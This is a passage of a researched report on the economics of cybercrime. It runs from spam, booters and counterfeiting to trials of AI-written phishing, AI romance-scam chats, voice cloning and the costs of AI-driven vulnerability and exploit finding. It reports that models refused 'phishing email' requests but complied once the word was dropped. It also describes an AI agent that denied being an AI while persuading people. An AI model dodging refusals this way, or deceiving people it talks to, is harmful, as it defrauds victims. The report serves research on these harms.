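If they were right about Storm, near-free email did not turn spam into a casual trade, because someone who only had pills to sell would have lost money buying spam at market prices. Making a profit took a team that could build and run a botnet. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) found that by 2010 the work had been divided up. Botnet owners commonly rented out their machines. "Affiliate programmes" provided the online shop, took the payments, arranged delivery and paid spammers a commission of 30% to 50% on sales. Someone who could bring in visitors no longer had to know how to do the rest. Newcomers seem to have got in mainly because other criminals had started selling them the difficult parts, long after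 email itself had become cheap.

### Why filters became a permanent expense

In mid-2004, the average email user received about 45 legitimate emails and 80 spam emails a day, according to industry figures used by Laurie and Clayton (2004) in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*. Spam's share of all email rose from 65% at that time to 80–90% in the years before 2012, when it showed signs of falling, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013).

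Filters kept most of the spam out of inboxes. Kanich and colleagues also had Storm send its spam to test accounts, and found that about 7 in every 100,000 pharmacy emails reached a Gmail inbox. Yahoo let through about 2 in 100,000, Hotmail none, and the commercial filter at the researchers' own department about 130. Many smaller email domains seemed to have no effective protection.

Spammers adapted to each defence. When email providers blocked the addresses of known spammers, spammers sent their messages through other people's infected computers. When filters looked for repeated text, spammers wrote software that made every message slightly different. They also sent more messages, because if a filter stops 99% of them and sending costs almost nothing, a spammer can reach the same number of people by sending 100 times as many. An email provider therefore has to keep paying for its filter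 however well it works, because the spam would get through without it.

Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. For every dollar that spam earned, other people lost about $100, not counting losses outside the United States. The estimate is rough, but it was more cautious than the often-quoted $50 billion, and Rao and Reiley thought the cost would have been much higher without private spending on filters.

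Before filters, the only defence against spam was the reader's own judgement, and few people would keep sorting 80 unwanted messages a day by hand. In this sense, cheap email changed the kind of harm by bringing more spam than readers would sort. Filters made email usable again, but spammers kept sending messages, and honest users pay for the filters, including those who would never have bought the advertised pills.

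### Charging for email in computing time

If spam exists because sending email is free, the obvious remedy is to charge for it. Few people wanted to pay for email, so in 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle before each message goes out. The puzzle takes a while to solve but almost no time to check. In the best-known version, hashcash, the computer tries one number after another until a scrambling formula, applied to the recipient's address, the time and that number, gives a result that starts with enough zeros. Someone who sends 20 emails a day would hardly notice the delay, but someone who sends millions would not have enough computers to solve all the puzzles.

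Laurie and Clayton worked out how hard the puzzle would have to be. The average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, excluding mailing lists, so the puzzle had to be easy enough for a computer to send well over that number.

Laurie and Clayton first assumed that spammers buy their own computers. A computer costs up to $1 a day to own and run, and the spammer wants to make another $1 a day in profit from it. Advertisers were paying about 0.005 cents per email but had once paid as much as 0.1 cents, and many could afford to do so again. An advertiser paying 0.1 cents breaks even with a profit of $33 per sale if 3 in 100,000 recipients buy, and sellers of fake medicine charged $59.95 for pills that cost $2.50 to make. At 0.1 cents per email, the spammer brings in the required $2 a day by sending 2,000 emails from each computer. To limit each computer to that number, each puzzle has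 to take about 43 seconds. The average user could still send 33 times as many emails as they needed to, or about 8 times as many once Laurie and Clayton allowed for spammers buying faster machines.

But spammers mostly used other people's computers. Suppose they controlled a million of them, a realistic number given that a single virus had infected between half a million and a million machines in January 2004. Keeping spam down to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each infected machine to 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take nearly six minutes. The average user could then send only about four times as many emails as they needed to.

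Real users vary much more than that. Laurie and Clayton looked at one day's records for about 50,000 customers of a large British internet provider. Although 93.5% of customers sent fewer than 60 emails, the two limits would have blocked 0.6% to 1.6% of customers over the day. Many people turn on their computer, send a batch of emails and turn it off again, so when counted by the hour, the limits would have got in the way of 5% to 13% of customers.

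The scheme would work only if honest and criminal senders differed by a factor of many thousands, but Laurie and Clayton found a factor of 4 or 8. They thought a version that spared trusted senders was possible but would be complicated and fragile. Any fixed burden on each attempt would have the same problem, because it falls on everyone, including people who would never attack anyone, and criminals can meet it with stolen resources.

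### The banks behind the spam

Levchenko and colleagues looked for a step in the spam business where spammers had few alternatives. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, worked out which affiliate programmes were behind the shops, and placed more than 100 orders for medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. When a customer pays by card, a network such as Visa or Mastercard moves the money from the customer's bank to the shop's bank. The researchers identified the shop's bank for 76 of their orders and found only 13 banks, three of which handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods advertised in the spam.

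A spammer who loses a web address can buy another for under a dollar, and a lost server is nearly as easy to replace. But a new bank account for card payments takes days or weeks to arrange, and few banks want such customers. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), banks also commonly hold back 10% of a risky shop's takings for three to six months to cover refunds, so a shop that loses its account may lose hundreds of thousands of dollars. Levchenko and colleagues kept placing orders for another four months. Many of the programmes changed banks in that time, but they moved almost entirely among banks the researchers already knew, and only one new bank appeared.

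Within a year, the owners of some well-known brands had tested this prediction. They bought counterfeits of their own products to find out which bank took the payment, then complained to the card networks, which could fine the bank. Microsoft began complaining in November 2011. According to Savage (2013), one seller of pirated software told its advertisers that same month that the bank had suddenly frozen its accounts. By January a leading spammer was writing that the sun was setting on the trade. Savage, who worked on all of these studies except Rao and Reiley's and Laurie and Clayton's, reports that 90% of the programmes selling pirated software folded and that new ones closed quickly.

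McCoy and colleagues found a smaller effect on the pharmacies, where brand owners had been less careful with their complaints. Some pharmacy programmes closed, while others lost orders or turned to riskier payment methods. These results cover only card sales, and people who wanted pirated software could presumably still get it in other ways. The messages cost as little to send as before, so spammers were limited by their ability to collect the money, as with Herley's money mules.

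### Denial-of-service attacks for hire

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home internet connection with so much traffic that it stops working. An attacker used to need a botnet, or the skill to get the same effect without one. The Storm botnet, for example, sometimes launched these attacks. "Booter" services now sell them through a website, where the customer chooses a target and the service launches the attack. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) puts the price at a few tens of dollars a month.

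Collier, in *Intervening in the market for DoS-for-hire services*, describes the customers of these services, known as booters, as young people with "basically zero technical skill", many of whom think the attacks are legal or do little harm. Denial-of-service attacks had been used for protest, but booter customers are often video-game players taking revenge on other players, according to Professional Security. It reported that the largest service was carrying out 30,000 to 50,000 attacks a day. In April 2018 police closed Webstresser, then the biggest marketplace of this kind, which had more than 136,000 registered users, according to Kelly's *DDoS Marketplace Shut Down After Europol Operation*. Europol, the European police agency, linked it to more than four million attacks, according to Sophos (2018). That is about 30 attacks for each registered user.

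This changed the kind of harm. Before attacks were for sale, a teenager who had just lost a game would not have built a botnet to get back at the winner, so the winner had little reason to fear an attack. The profit models leave out customers who buy attacks for revenge. The sellers do want money, though, and they have to run servers, advertise and keep their customers happy. So police could affect many amateurs by going after a few businesses.

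The customers' lack of skill also made the businesses easier to find. Collier points out that if a booter took serious precautions to protect itself, its customers could not work out how to use it. Many customers also believed they were doing nothing illegal, so the police had reason to think warnings might work.

*Booting the Booters* compares the booters' own published attack counts, which they have an obvious reason to exaggerate, with five years of independent measurements. Many booters work by "reflection". They send small requests to badly configured servers around the world, with the victim's address forged as the sender's, so the servers send their much larger replies to the victim. The researchers ran decoy servers, typically about 65 at a time, that looked usable for reflection and recorded attempts to use them.

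Collier and colleagues concluded that police action worked, which they noted was unusual. Arresting or sentencing one person did little lasting good, but attacks fell after broad waves of arrests and website seizures, and after Hackforums, a hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. Advertisements warning potential customers also helped. The researchers suggested that police concentrate on the people who manage the servers, who may be hard to replace because the job needs moderate skill but is tedious and brings little status.

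Later results are less encouraging. *Taking Down Booters*, a post on Light Blue Touchpaper, the blog of security researchers at the University of Cambridge, covers two further waves of seizures. After the first, in December 2022, the number of denial-of-service attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but recovered after about six weeks and in some cases rose above its earlier level. The second, in May 2023, had almost no measurable effect. The two largest booters lost no business in either wave, by their own figures. Police had also set up fake booters so that customers could not be sure who was taking their money, but it is hard to measure how many people this put off.

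The bank complaints seem to have done more lasting damage than the website seizures, probably because a bank account is much harder to replace than a website. Most booters shut down after a few weeks even without police attention, according to Collier, so customers are used to finding a new one. The police have reduced attacks for several weeks at a time, but people without botnets can still launch them.

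### Home-printed banknotes

Forging a convincing banknote once took a printing press, plates and someone who knew how to use them, and a gang that had paid for all this wanted to print a great many notes. Colour copiers, and then scanners and inkjet printers, made a rough version possible at home. According to the US National Research Council's report *A Path to the Next Generation of U.S. Banknotes* (2007), casual counterfeiters, who print notes on ordinary office equipment, had joined the professionals but had not replaced them. The most capable forgers had the backing of a state. Banknote designers therefore had to stop people with very different skills, and a feature that stops a teenager with a scanner may not stop a professional.

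Home-made notes are usually poor copies, but each one only has to fool one busy shop assistant. Casual forgers are limited by how many notes they can spend, because somebody has to hand over each one in person, often in front of a camera, and the risk of arrest grows with every note. Cheap printing doesn't change this, so a forger who can print 1,000 notes in an afternoon may still struggle to pass 20 of them. Home printing therefore brought in new forgers without letting each of them reach as many victims as a spammer can.

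Banknote designers responded with features that scanners can't capture or inkjet printers can't reproduce. From the 1990s, American notes gained a thread inside the paper, a watermark that shows against the light, and ink that changes colour when the note is tilted. They also gained tiny lettering that home equipment blurred, though this protection weakens as printers get sharper. The makers of some copiers and image-editing programs added software that recognises banknotes and refuses to process them.

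These defences still depend on people looking at their money, and a professional can imitate some of the features well enough to fool most people. But the government has a big advantage, because every forger of a dollar bill has to copy the same original, and the government designs it.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

In each of these cases, one step of the attack became cheap, and defenders then focused on another step that had not. Spammers could send as many emails as they liked but had trouble finding a bank, and home counterfeiters could print any number of notes but not the watermark. The kind of harm still changed, because many booter customers and home counterfeiters would never have attacked anyone at the old price.

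AI may be harder to contain because it can make several steps cheaper at once. The spammers of 2008 could send a message for almost nothing, but their software only shuffled words within a template, and nobody answered the replies. A language model can write the messages and answer the replies, and may also help recruit new money mules.

The tools also differ in who controls them. A booter is a business, and police can seize its website or arrest the people who run it. No one can take back an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it. The refusals built into copiers and editing software worked partly because most people could not remove them, which is not true of an open-weight model's safeguards.

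Forged images and voices also have no equivalent of redesigning the banknote. No one issues faces the way a central bank issues notes, and a person whose photograph is online can't add a watermark to every copy. Pressure on banks, which did the most damage to spammers, can't help either when the forger doesn't want money.

Crimes that end in a payment are closer to the old cases, because the criminal still has to collect the money. But complaints to card networks worked because customers were buying something by card and the banks risked a fine. When a victim sends money by bank transfer or cryptocurrency, there may be no small group of banks for investigators to complain about.

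## Experiments on fraud: scam messages and scam conversations

Language models can tailor a message to one person's work and keep up a conversation for a week. To measure how well they deceive people, researchers have sent volunteers and employees scam messages, some written by AI and some by humans, and counted how many people did what the message asked. Because the researchers choose at random who gets which message, they can separate the effect of AI from everything else that changes over the years. But they can't steal from participants, so they measure a milder outcome, usually a click on a link.

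### Personalised phishing emails

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, 2024) tested whether language models could run a spear-phishing campaign without human help. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists, offered each a $5 gift card, and asked for their university and field of work. The volunteers agreed to receive marketing emails and learned only afterwards that the emails imitated phishing. For some of them, an AI agent searched the web, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it, such as an invitation to collaborate on research similar to the recipient's own. Most models refused to write a "phishing email" but complied when the researchers asked for an "email".

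Among people who got an ordinary phishing email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails written by human experts, 54% for emails written by AI alone, and 56% for AI emails that a person had checked. Each AI email cost about four cents. Doing the same research and writing by hand for four people took the researchers 34 minutes per target.

The equal 54% click rates do not establish that the AI and expert emails were equally effective. Each group had about 25 people, so a true gap of 20 percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. The experts also sent one email about interdisciplinary research to their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person separately. People who have just signed up for emails related to their field are presumably more likely to click on one than most people.

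The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), estimates the profits from these click rates. It assumes that a successful attack brings in $136, an industry estimate, and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment. The researchers found no credible payment rate for phishing, so they used the median rate at which legitimate businesses turn clicks into sales. At US wages, an expert who spends half an hour on each target would be $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job, while someone using the AI tool would be $66 an hour better off.

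The half-hour matters a great deal, though, because the experts' one email in the trial served about 25 people. If it took half an hour to write, that is just over a minute per person, and by the same formula the expert comes out about $52 an hour ahead, not far behind the AI. Heiding and colleagues point out that one email wouldn't suit a larger and more varied group. So AI has the greatest advantage when the targets differ so much that each needs a separate email, as Brundage and colleagues expected in 2018.

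Heiding and colleagues also estimated the cost of building the tool at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. To earn that back, a phisher on the average global wage would have to write to between 2,832 and 45,860 people, depending on how many clicks lead to a payment. Few amateurs could build such a tool, so newcomers will mostly be people with technical skill as long as phishers have to build their own. That would change if somebody sold the tool as a service, as booters did with denial-of-service attacks.

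Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial at a German university with 7,741 staff, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They added their emails to the university's regular phishing training. Starting with only staff email addresses, they searched the web and found public information about 4,010 people. Small open-weight models wrote personalized emails to 3,310 of them, on topics such as conferences and collaborations. A senior researcher wrote to another 100 using the same information, spending seven minutes on each email. The rest of the staff got a generic email written by either a human or an AI.

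Personal emails drew clicks from 10.0% of recipients when AI wrote them and 24.2% when a human with seven minutes did. For generic emails, the rates were 3.7% (AI) and 4.1% (human). Heiding and colleagues had found no difference between personal emails from AI and from humans. The choice of model is one likely reason the results differ. Czybik and colleagues used models that ran on a single graphics card, because an attacker who wants secrecy would avoid a company's servers. When they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles.

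Czybik and colleagues report that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate, but this overstates its effect, because the personal emails went only to staff with information online, who also clicked more on generic emails. Of the 600 such staff who got a generic email, about 7% clicked on the AI version and about 5% on the human version. Personalisation therefore raised the click rate by about half compared with the generic AI email, and roughly doubled it compared with the human one. It hardly helped with the third of people who had the longest profiles, of whom 6.3% clicked on a personal email and 5.6% on the generic AI one. The researchers found that when the models had more material, they paraphrased it and strayed from the details that make an email convincing.

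The conditions of the trial affected the click rate in both directions. The university required the researchers to warn staff of the exercise in advance, which probably made people more careful. The researchers also put their own server on the spam filter's list of trusted senders. When they tested the emails on the university's filter, it flagged only one of 3,949, so the wording would not have got them blocked. But filters also block web domains that have sent too much email, which a real phisher would have to get around. Staff could not opt out of the training, so the researchers read every email before sending it, removed four, and recorded the clicks anonymously.

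Other trials differ on whether humans or AI write the better phishing email, and much of the difference seems to come from when the trials were run. In a 2023 test by IBM, 14% of recipients clicked on the human email and 11% on the AI one, according to SecurityWeek. The same article reports that AI emails from Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, were 31% less effective than its experts' emails in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025. Hoxhunt benefits if customers worry about AI phishing, so its figures need some caution. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) found that, among roughly 9,000 university employees, emails that seemed to come from inside the organisation worked about equally well whether a human or an AI wrote them. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI emails to 108 older volunteers,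 12 of whom clicked, but had no human emails for comparison.

### The cost of a successful email

The German trial allows a comparison of the methods by price. An AI email cost Czybik and colleagues about three cents. At the two average hourly wages that Heiding and colleagues used, $34.55 for the US and $2.25 for the world, the expert's seven minutes are worth $4.03 or 26 cents. They also put the cost of sending any email at one cent, since phishers must keep buying new web domains to get past filters. The last column of the table divides the cost per click by 2.35%, the share of clicks they assumed would lead to a payment.

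| Method | Cost per email | Click rate | Cost per click | Smallest average loss that pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic bulk email | $0.01 | 4.1% | $0.24 | $10 |
| Personal email by AI | $0.04 | 10.0% | $0.40 | $17 |
| Personal email by an expert, global wage | $0.27 | 24.2% | $1.12 | $48 |
| Personal email by an expert, US wage | $4.04 | 24.2% | $16.67 | $709 |

Bulk email is still the cheapest way to get a click, and phishing was already cheap before AI. AI has sharply cut the cost of writing to each target personally. An expert paid US wages would lose money by writing to people who stand to lose less than about $709 each, while software can profitably write to people who would lose $17. If these figures are roughly right, scammers can now profit from sending personal emails to people with very little money, as Carlini and colleagues expected for break-ins.

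Personalized emails also catch people who ignore generic ones. On a list of 1,000 addresses, bulk email gets about 41 clicks and AI emails get about 100. The AI emails cost $30 more, or about 50 cents per extra click, which is worth paying for the scammer if victims lose more than about $22 on average.

By the same calculation, if each victim loses $136, a phisher makes about 50 cents per target with an expert paid the global wage of $2.25 an hour, 28 cents with AI, and 12 cents with bulk email. A phisher with a short list of targets would therefore make more with the expert, if someone who writes that well will work for that wage. AI is more profitable when the list is long, because the expert gets through fewer than nine targets an hour.

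All of this depends on what happens after the click, which none of these trials observed. The victim still has to type in a password or send money, the bank may stop the payment, and the criminal needs somewhere to receive it. The table leaves out the cost of money mules and the hours spent on each person who clicks. Heiding and colleagues considered rates of payment per click from 0.6% to 7.9%. At the lowest rate, a victim would have to lose at least $67 to cover the cost of an AI email, and at the highest, $5. Their estimate for the AI tool is just as sensitive to the click rate. If 10% of people clicked, as in the German trial, instead of the 54% in their own, a phisher would have to write to about 69,000 people to recover the cost of the tool at the middle payment rate, and would never recover it at the lowest.

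The recipients are also unusual. University staff who get regular phishing training are probably harder to fool than the average person, and students who volunteered for emails about their field are probably easier. Some researchers avoid sending anything. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) cites ethical concerns about testing its emails on the people they targeted, so it had one group of volunteers judge three AI emails alongside harmless ones and another group judge three real phishing emails in the same way. Ratings like these can show that an email looks plausible, but they are even weaker evidence of losses than clicks are.

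### Conversations that last for weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger becomes the victim's online friend or lover over weeks or months and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. This takes a great deal of conversation. Criminal groups in Southeast Asia force trafficked people to do much of it, holding them in compounds and threatening them with violence if they miss their quotas. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) studied whether AI could take over this work, first by interviewing people who had done it and then by running an experiment.

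Researchers interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025. Most were low-level scammers who had survived trafficking, and 30 were more senior, such as team leaders and money launderers. The insiders described three stages. In the "hook", workers message large numbers of strangers, often pretending to have the wrong number, and find out about their jobs and savings. In the "line", they build trust by chatting every day, following scripts and a prepared persona. Once the victim trusts them, they hand the conversation to a senior specialist for the "sinker", in which the victim sees fake profits and is pressured to invest more.

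In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the hook and line stages of the scam. The other 13% handled the sinker stage, management, money laundering and technology. Workers dropped people who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts. Herley's model predicts this kind of screening when conversations take a lot of labor.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 insiders interviewed from then on said workers used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, draft replies, and translate into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. A few groups had begun to automate greetings or let one worker chat with several victims at once, but no one reported a scam that ran without people. The insiders said the main obstacle was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

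Most studies of scam conversations, including Squire's, use simulated victims. *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams* (2026), which also had models play both sides, acknowledges that such victims can't fully reproduce people's emotions or unpredictability. Gressel and colleagues simulated a scam with real people. Each of the 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. Participants thought both partners were human, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic. The agent had a backstory, made small typing errors, waited before replying, went offline at night, and denied being an AI. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training in scammers' methods.

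At the end of the week, participants reported significantly more trust in the AI partner than in the human one. They had sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages, and one called its company "almost addictive". On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app that stood in for the fake investment platform. The AI persuaded ten participants (46%) and the humans persuaded four (18%). Some participants had briefly suspected the AI but accepted its excuses. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants identified it correctly.

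This trial is the closest anyone has come to testing whether AI can replace scam labour, but a difference of six people is weak evidence. The apps also differed, with the humans recommending a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which people may have found more useful. The human partners had far less practice than real scammers and no quota to meet, so they were probably easier to outperform. The researchers told participants to keep chatting, whereas a real scammer loses most people in the first few messages. For ethical reasons, the researchers kept the trial to a week, monitored the chats for signs of distress, and could not ask for money, though the ethics board let them hide the AI until the end.

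If AI does match the workers, the gangs' wage and security costs would fall, but their victims might not change much, so the harm would change only in degree. It would change more if gangs used AI to reach new victims, by continuing to talk to people they now drop as too poor or too doubtful, or by working in languages that none of their workers speak. People without a guarded compound could also enter the business. The specialists and launderers would then become the bottleneck, though Gressel and colleagues expect gangs to keep humans in the final stage because a mistake there wastes weeks of work.

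### Cloned voices

Researchers can compare AI-written emails and chats with those of a skilled human, but hardly anyone can imitate a stranger's voice, as Brundage and colleagues noted. Researchers therefore compare a cloned voice with the real person's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 people's voices from two recordings each, using ElevenLabs, a commercial service that sells instant cloning for as little as $5 a month.

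In one test, 304 people listened to pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking. They judged a clone and its original to be the same person about 80% of the time. They rarely made this mistake with two different people whose voices were similar, so they weren't just saying yes to everything. In the other test, 300 people heard one clip at a time and said whether it was real or AI. They correctly identified 61% of the clones as AI, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and mistook about a third of the genuine recordings for AI.

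*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) found a lower rate in a test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person only 59% of the time. They did so 69% of the time for two real recordings of one person and 26% of the time for recordings of two different people, so the clones were only a little less convincing than real recordings. The rate may be lower than in the earlier study because public figures sound different from one interview to the next.

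Most listening tests find that people tell clones from real voices 60% to 80% of the time, according to *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026). Knowing the speaker doesn't always help. In one experiment the paper describes, people heard a clone of the voice of a professor they knew and recognised it correctly in only 37% of cases. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a study in which older people were easier to fool. Participants in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance, partly because they often mistook human voices for artificial ones.

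These tests probably overstate how well people detect fake voices on the phone, because a listener who has been asked whether a voice is real will focus on the voice, while someone who answers a call from a frightened relative will be thinking about the relative. But the person on the phone can ask a question that only the relative could answer, or hang up and call back, which a listener in an experiment can't do.

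*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) describes a test in which software called people and spoke with them. Participants played a secretary who held made-up confidential information, and 46 of the 60 in the first round gave some of it away. In the last round, after the strongest warnings, 20 of 60 still did. Participants had nothing of their own to lose, and the researchers had no human callers for comparison.

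Long before voice cloning, fraudsters called grandparents, claimed to be a grandson in trouble, and relied on a bad line or panic to explain the unfamiliar voice. The most informative experiment on voice fraud would measure how much cloning adds, by comparing how many people agree to pay after that call and after the same call in a clone of the grandson's voice. None of these studies did this, and an ethics board is unlikely to allow it because it would mean frightening people about their families.

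## Tests that put a price on AI hacking

Tests of hacking come closer than tests of fraud to measuring what an attempt costs and what it achieves. Researchers can break into their own copy of a program to see whether an attack works, but they can't rob the volunteers in a phishing trial. They can also calculate what the attack cost, because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, although these prices go out of date quickly.

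### How fast AI gets cheaper

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price at which any model could reach a given score on a test. It found that this price had fallen about 13-fold a year over the past five years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna got the same score for four hundredths of a cent a question.

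The price of a given score drops by 66% a quarter when a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to offer an ability can charge extra for it until competitors catch up. If hacking follows the same pattern, a new kind of attack will get cheaper fastest in its first months, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the fall at 5- to 10-fold a year and cites earlier estimates from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test. The five tests behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games such as chess, and none involves hacking. Roodman and Bye call such tests an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in practice.

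An attack can also get cheaper because more attempts work. The cost of a success is the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. If an attempt costs $2 and one in 100 works, a success costs $200. If a better model succeeds one time in four at the same price per attempt, a success costs $8.

### What attacks cost in 2025

Carlini and colleagues, who predicted that AI would make little-used software and ordinary people worth attacking, also measured the cost of some of these attacks in 2025. They first asked what a criminal could find after getting into somebody's computer. In place of stolen files, they used half a million emails to and from 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company. The emails have been public since 2002.

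A conventional tool, of the kind companies use to stop confidential data leaking, searched all the emails for $1.50. It found just over 300 passwords, and about three in ten of its hits were false. A language model found more than 600 passwords, with fewer than one false hit in 20, but cost between $60 and $100. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the model was more profitable if a password was worth more than 40 cents, or a credit card number more than $4.48. They assumed that removing false hits cost nothing, which favours the older tool. They also noted that people emailed passwords far more often in 2002, so a modern inbox would probably yield fewer.

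The model's advantage was larger in some languages. The researchers translated 1,000 documents, half of them containing passwords, into ten languages. The older tool did about as well in French, German, Russian and Spanish as in English, but in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin it found only 21 passwords, less than a tenth as many as in English. The model's results varied by no more than 6% across languages. People who write in Bengali had some protection as long as nobody did the work of building a separate tool for their language. A language model needs no separate tool, so they are potential new victims.

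Searching the same emails for blackmail material was much more expensive. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do it reliably, and it correctly identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague. Running it on everyone's emails would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, for example, the search would cost $20 a person, but the blackmailer would need more than $3,000 from the one victim to make a profit. If the price fell 13-fold, the blackmailer would break even at about $230.

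The table gives the cost per find in four of the 2025 searches. The last column shows what the same find would cost a year later if the cost of hacking fell at the rate in the general estimates, though nobody has established that it does.

| Search | Cost in 2025 | What it found | Cost per find | Cost per find after a 5- to 13-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails, for passwords | $60 to $100 | More than 600 passwords | 10 to 17 cents | 1 to 3 cents |
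| 680 Enron phone recordings, for wrongdoing | Up to $15 | 3 incriminating conversations | $5 | $0.40 to $1 |
| 200 browser extensions, for flaws | $270 | 3 serious flaws | $90 | $7 to $18 |
| 1 million images from the web, for private financial papers | About $10,000 | 12 images | About $830 | $64 to $170 |

The test of little-used software covered 200 browser extensions, small programs that add features to a web browser, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model reported flaws in 54 of them, and the researchers checked these by hand and found that 19 were real. If each check took an hour at $34.55, the average US wage in the phishing estimates, the checking would have cost nearly $1,900, about seven times as much as the model. The model could not turn the flaws into working attacks, so an attacker would have had to pay somebody to do that too.

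Carlini and colleagues judged that these attacks were not yet profitable. Companies with millions of users offer an average reward of $501 for reports of a similar flaw, so a flaw in an extension with a few hundred users is presumably worth much less. When the researchers warned the developers, only one replied and fixed the problem, so the cost of an attack was protecting these users more than the developers were.

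In one smaller test, a model used the same instructions to steal passwords from five web servers built on different software, a kind of variety that Herley had counted as a protection. In another, it cost $3 to have a model order a $500 transfer on a bank's website, but the real bank asks customers to confirm any payment to a new recipient, which would still have blocked the theft. AI made it cheap to order the transfer but no easier to get past the confirmation.

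### Claude Mythos Preview

About a year later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could fix flaws before similar models became widely available. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a main reason for this caution was the model's skill at turning flaws into working exploits and combining them into complete attacks.

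Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, had the model search for flaws in some of the most carefully checked software in the world, with almost no human help after the first request. One target was OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. About 1,000 runs cost less than $20,000 in total and found several dozen flaws, at a few hundred dollars each. The most serious was 27 years old and would have let an attacker remotely crash other people's machines.

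The run that found this flaw cost less than $50. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. An attacker who wanted this flaw would have had to budget for the whole search.

They also searched FFmpeg, a program that many large services use to process video. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw and several others. The old flaw would be hard to use in an attack, so it may have been worth very little to a criminal.

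These prices cover searches, but an attacker also needs a working exploit, which models could not produce in the extension test. In an experiment with the Firefox browser, researchers asked Anthropic's previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn a set of flaws it had found in one component into exploits. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. If an attempt cost the same with both models, the cost of a working exploit fell about 90-fold. The real fall is probably smaller, because a stronger model usually costs more to run, but it would still be far faster than the general decline in AI prices.

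The researchers also gave the model a list of 100 publicly known flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. It picked 40 that looked usable and produced working exploits for more than half of those. Attackers can still use such flaws after a fix is published, because many machines go a long time without the update. The owners of those machines have relied on attackers needing time to turn a published fix into an attack. Professional security testers said some of the exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks.

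### Could skilled people already do this?

As far as anybody knows, no one found the 27-year-old flaw between 1998 and 2026, though people could have read the same code. Either nobody paid a skilled person to look hard enough in the right place, or skilled people looked and missed it. Anyone who thinks AI only automates existing skills would presumably say that a good engineer could have found it.

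The history of FFmpeg supports the second explanation. Security researchers had fed programs like it millions of random files to see what would break, and had written papers on how to do this. Human reviewers had also read the code, yet the flaw had survived since 2010. The claim that skilled people "could already" find it is at best unproven.

For OpenBSD, the first explanation is also plausible. Crashing other people's machines earns most criminals little, so the profit-seekers in Herley's models had no reason to pay for the search. The price was within reach, since $20,000 buys about 14 weeks of work at the average US wage, though less of an expert's time. Nobody has measured how many flaws an expert would find for the same money, so it is not clear that the model was cheaper than a person at this task. But a company can start a thousand model searches on the same day, and few experts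 would want to spend months on code that everyone assumes is sound. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues similarly say that a model can check the files people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

So searches for flaws were limited partly by the number of people willing and able to do them, much as the number of available FBI agents limited how many cars could be followed. Removing that limit is a change in kind for anyone whose software was safe because nobody had examined it closely. It matters less to a state's intelligence service, which could always pay for the search and may have found some of these flaws and kept them secret.

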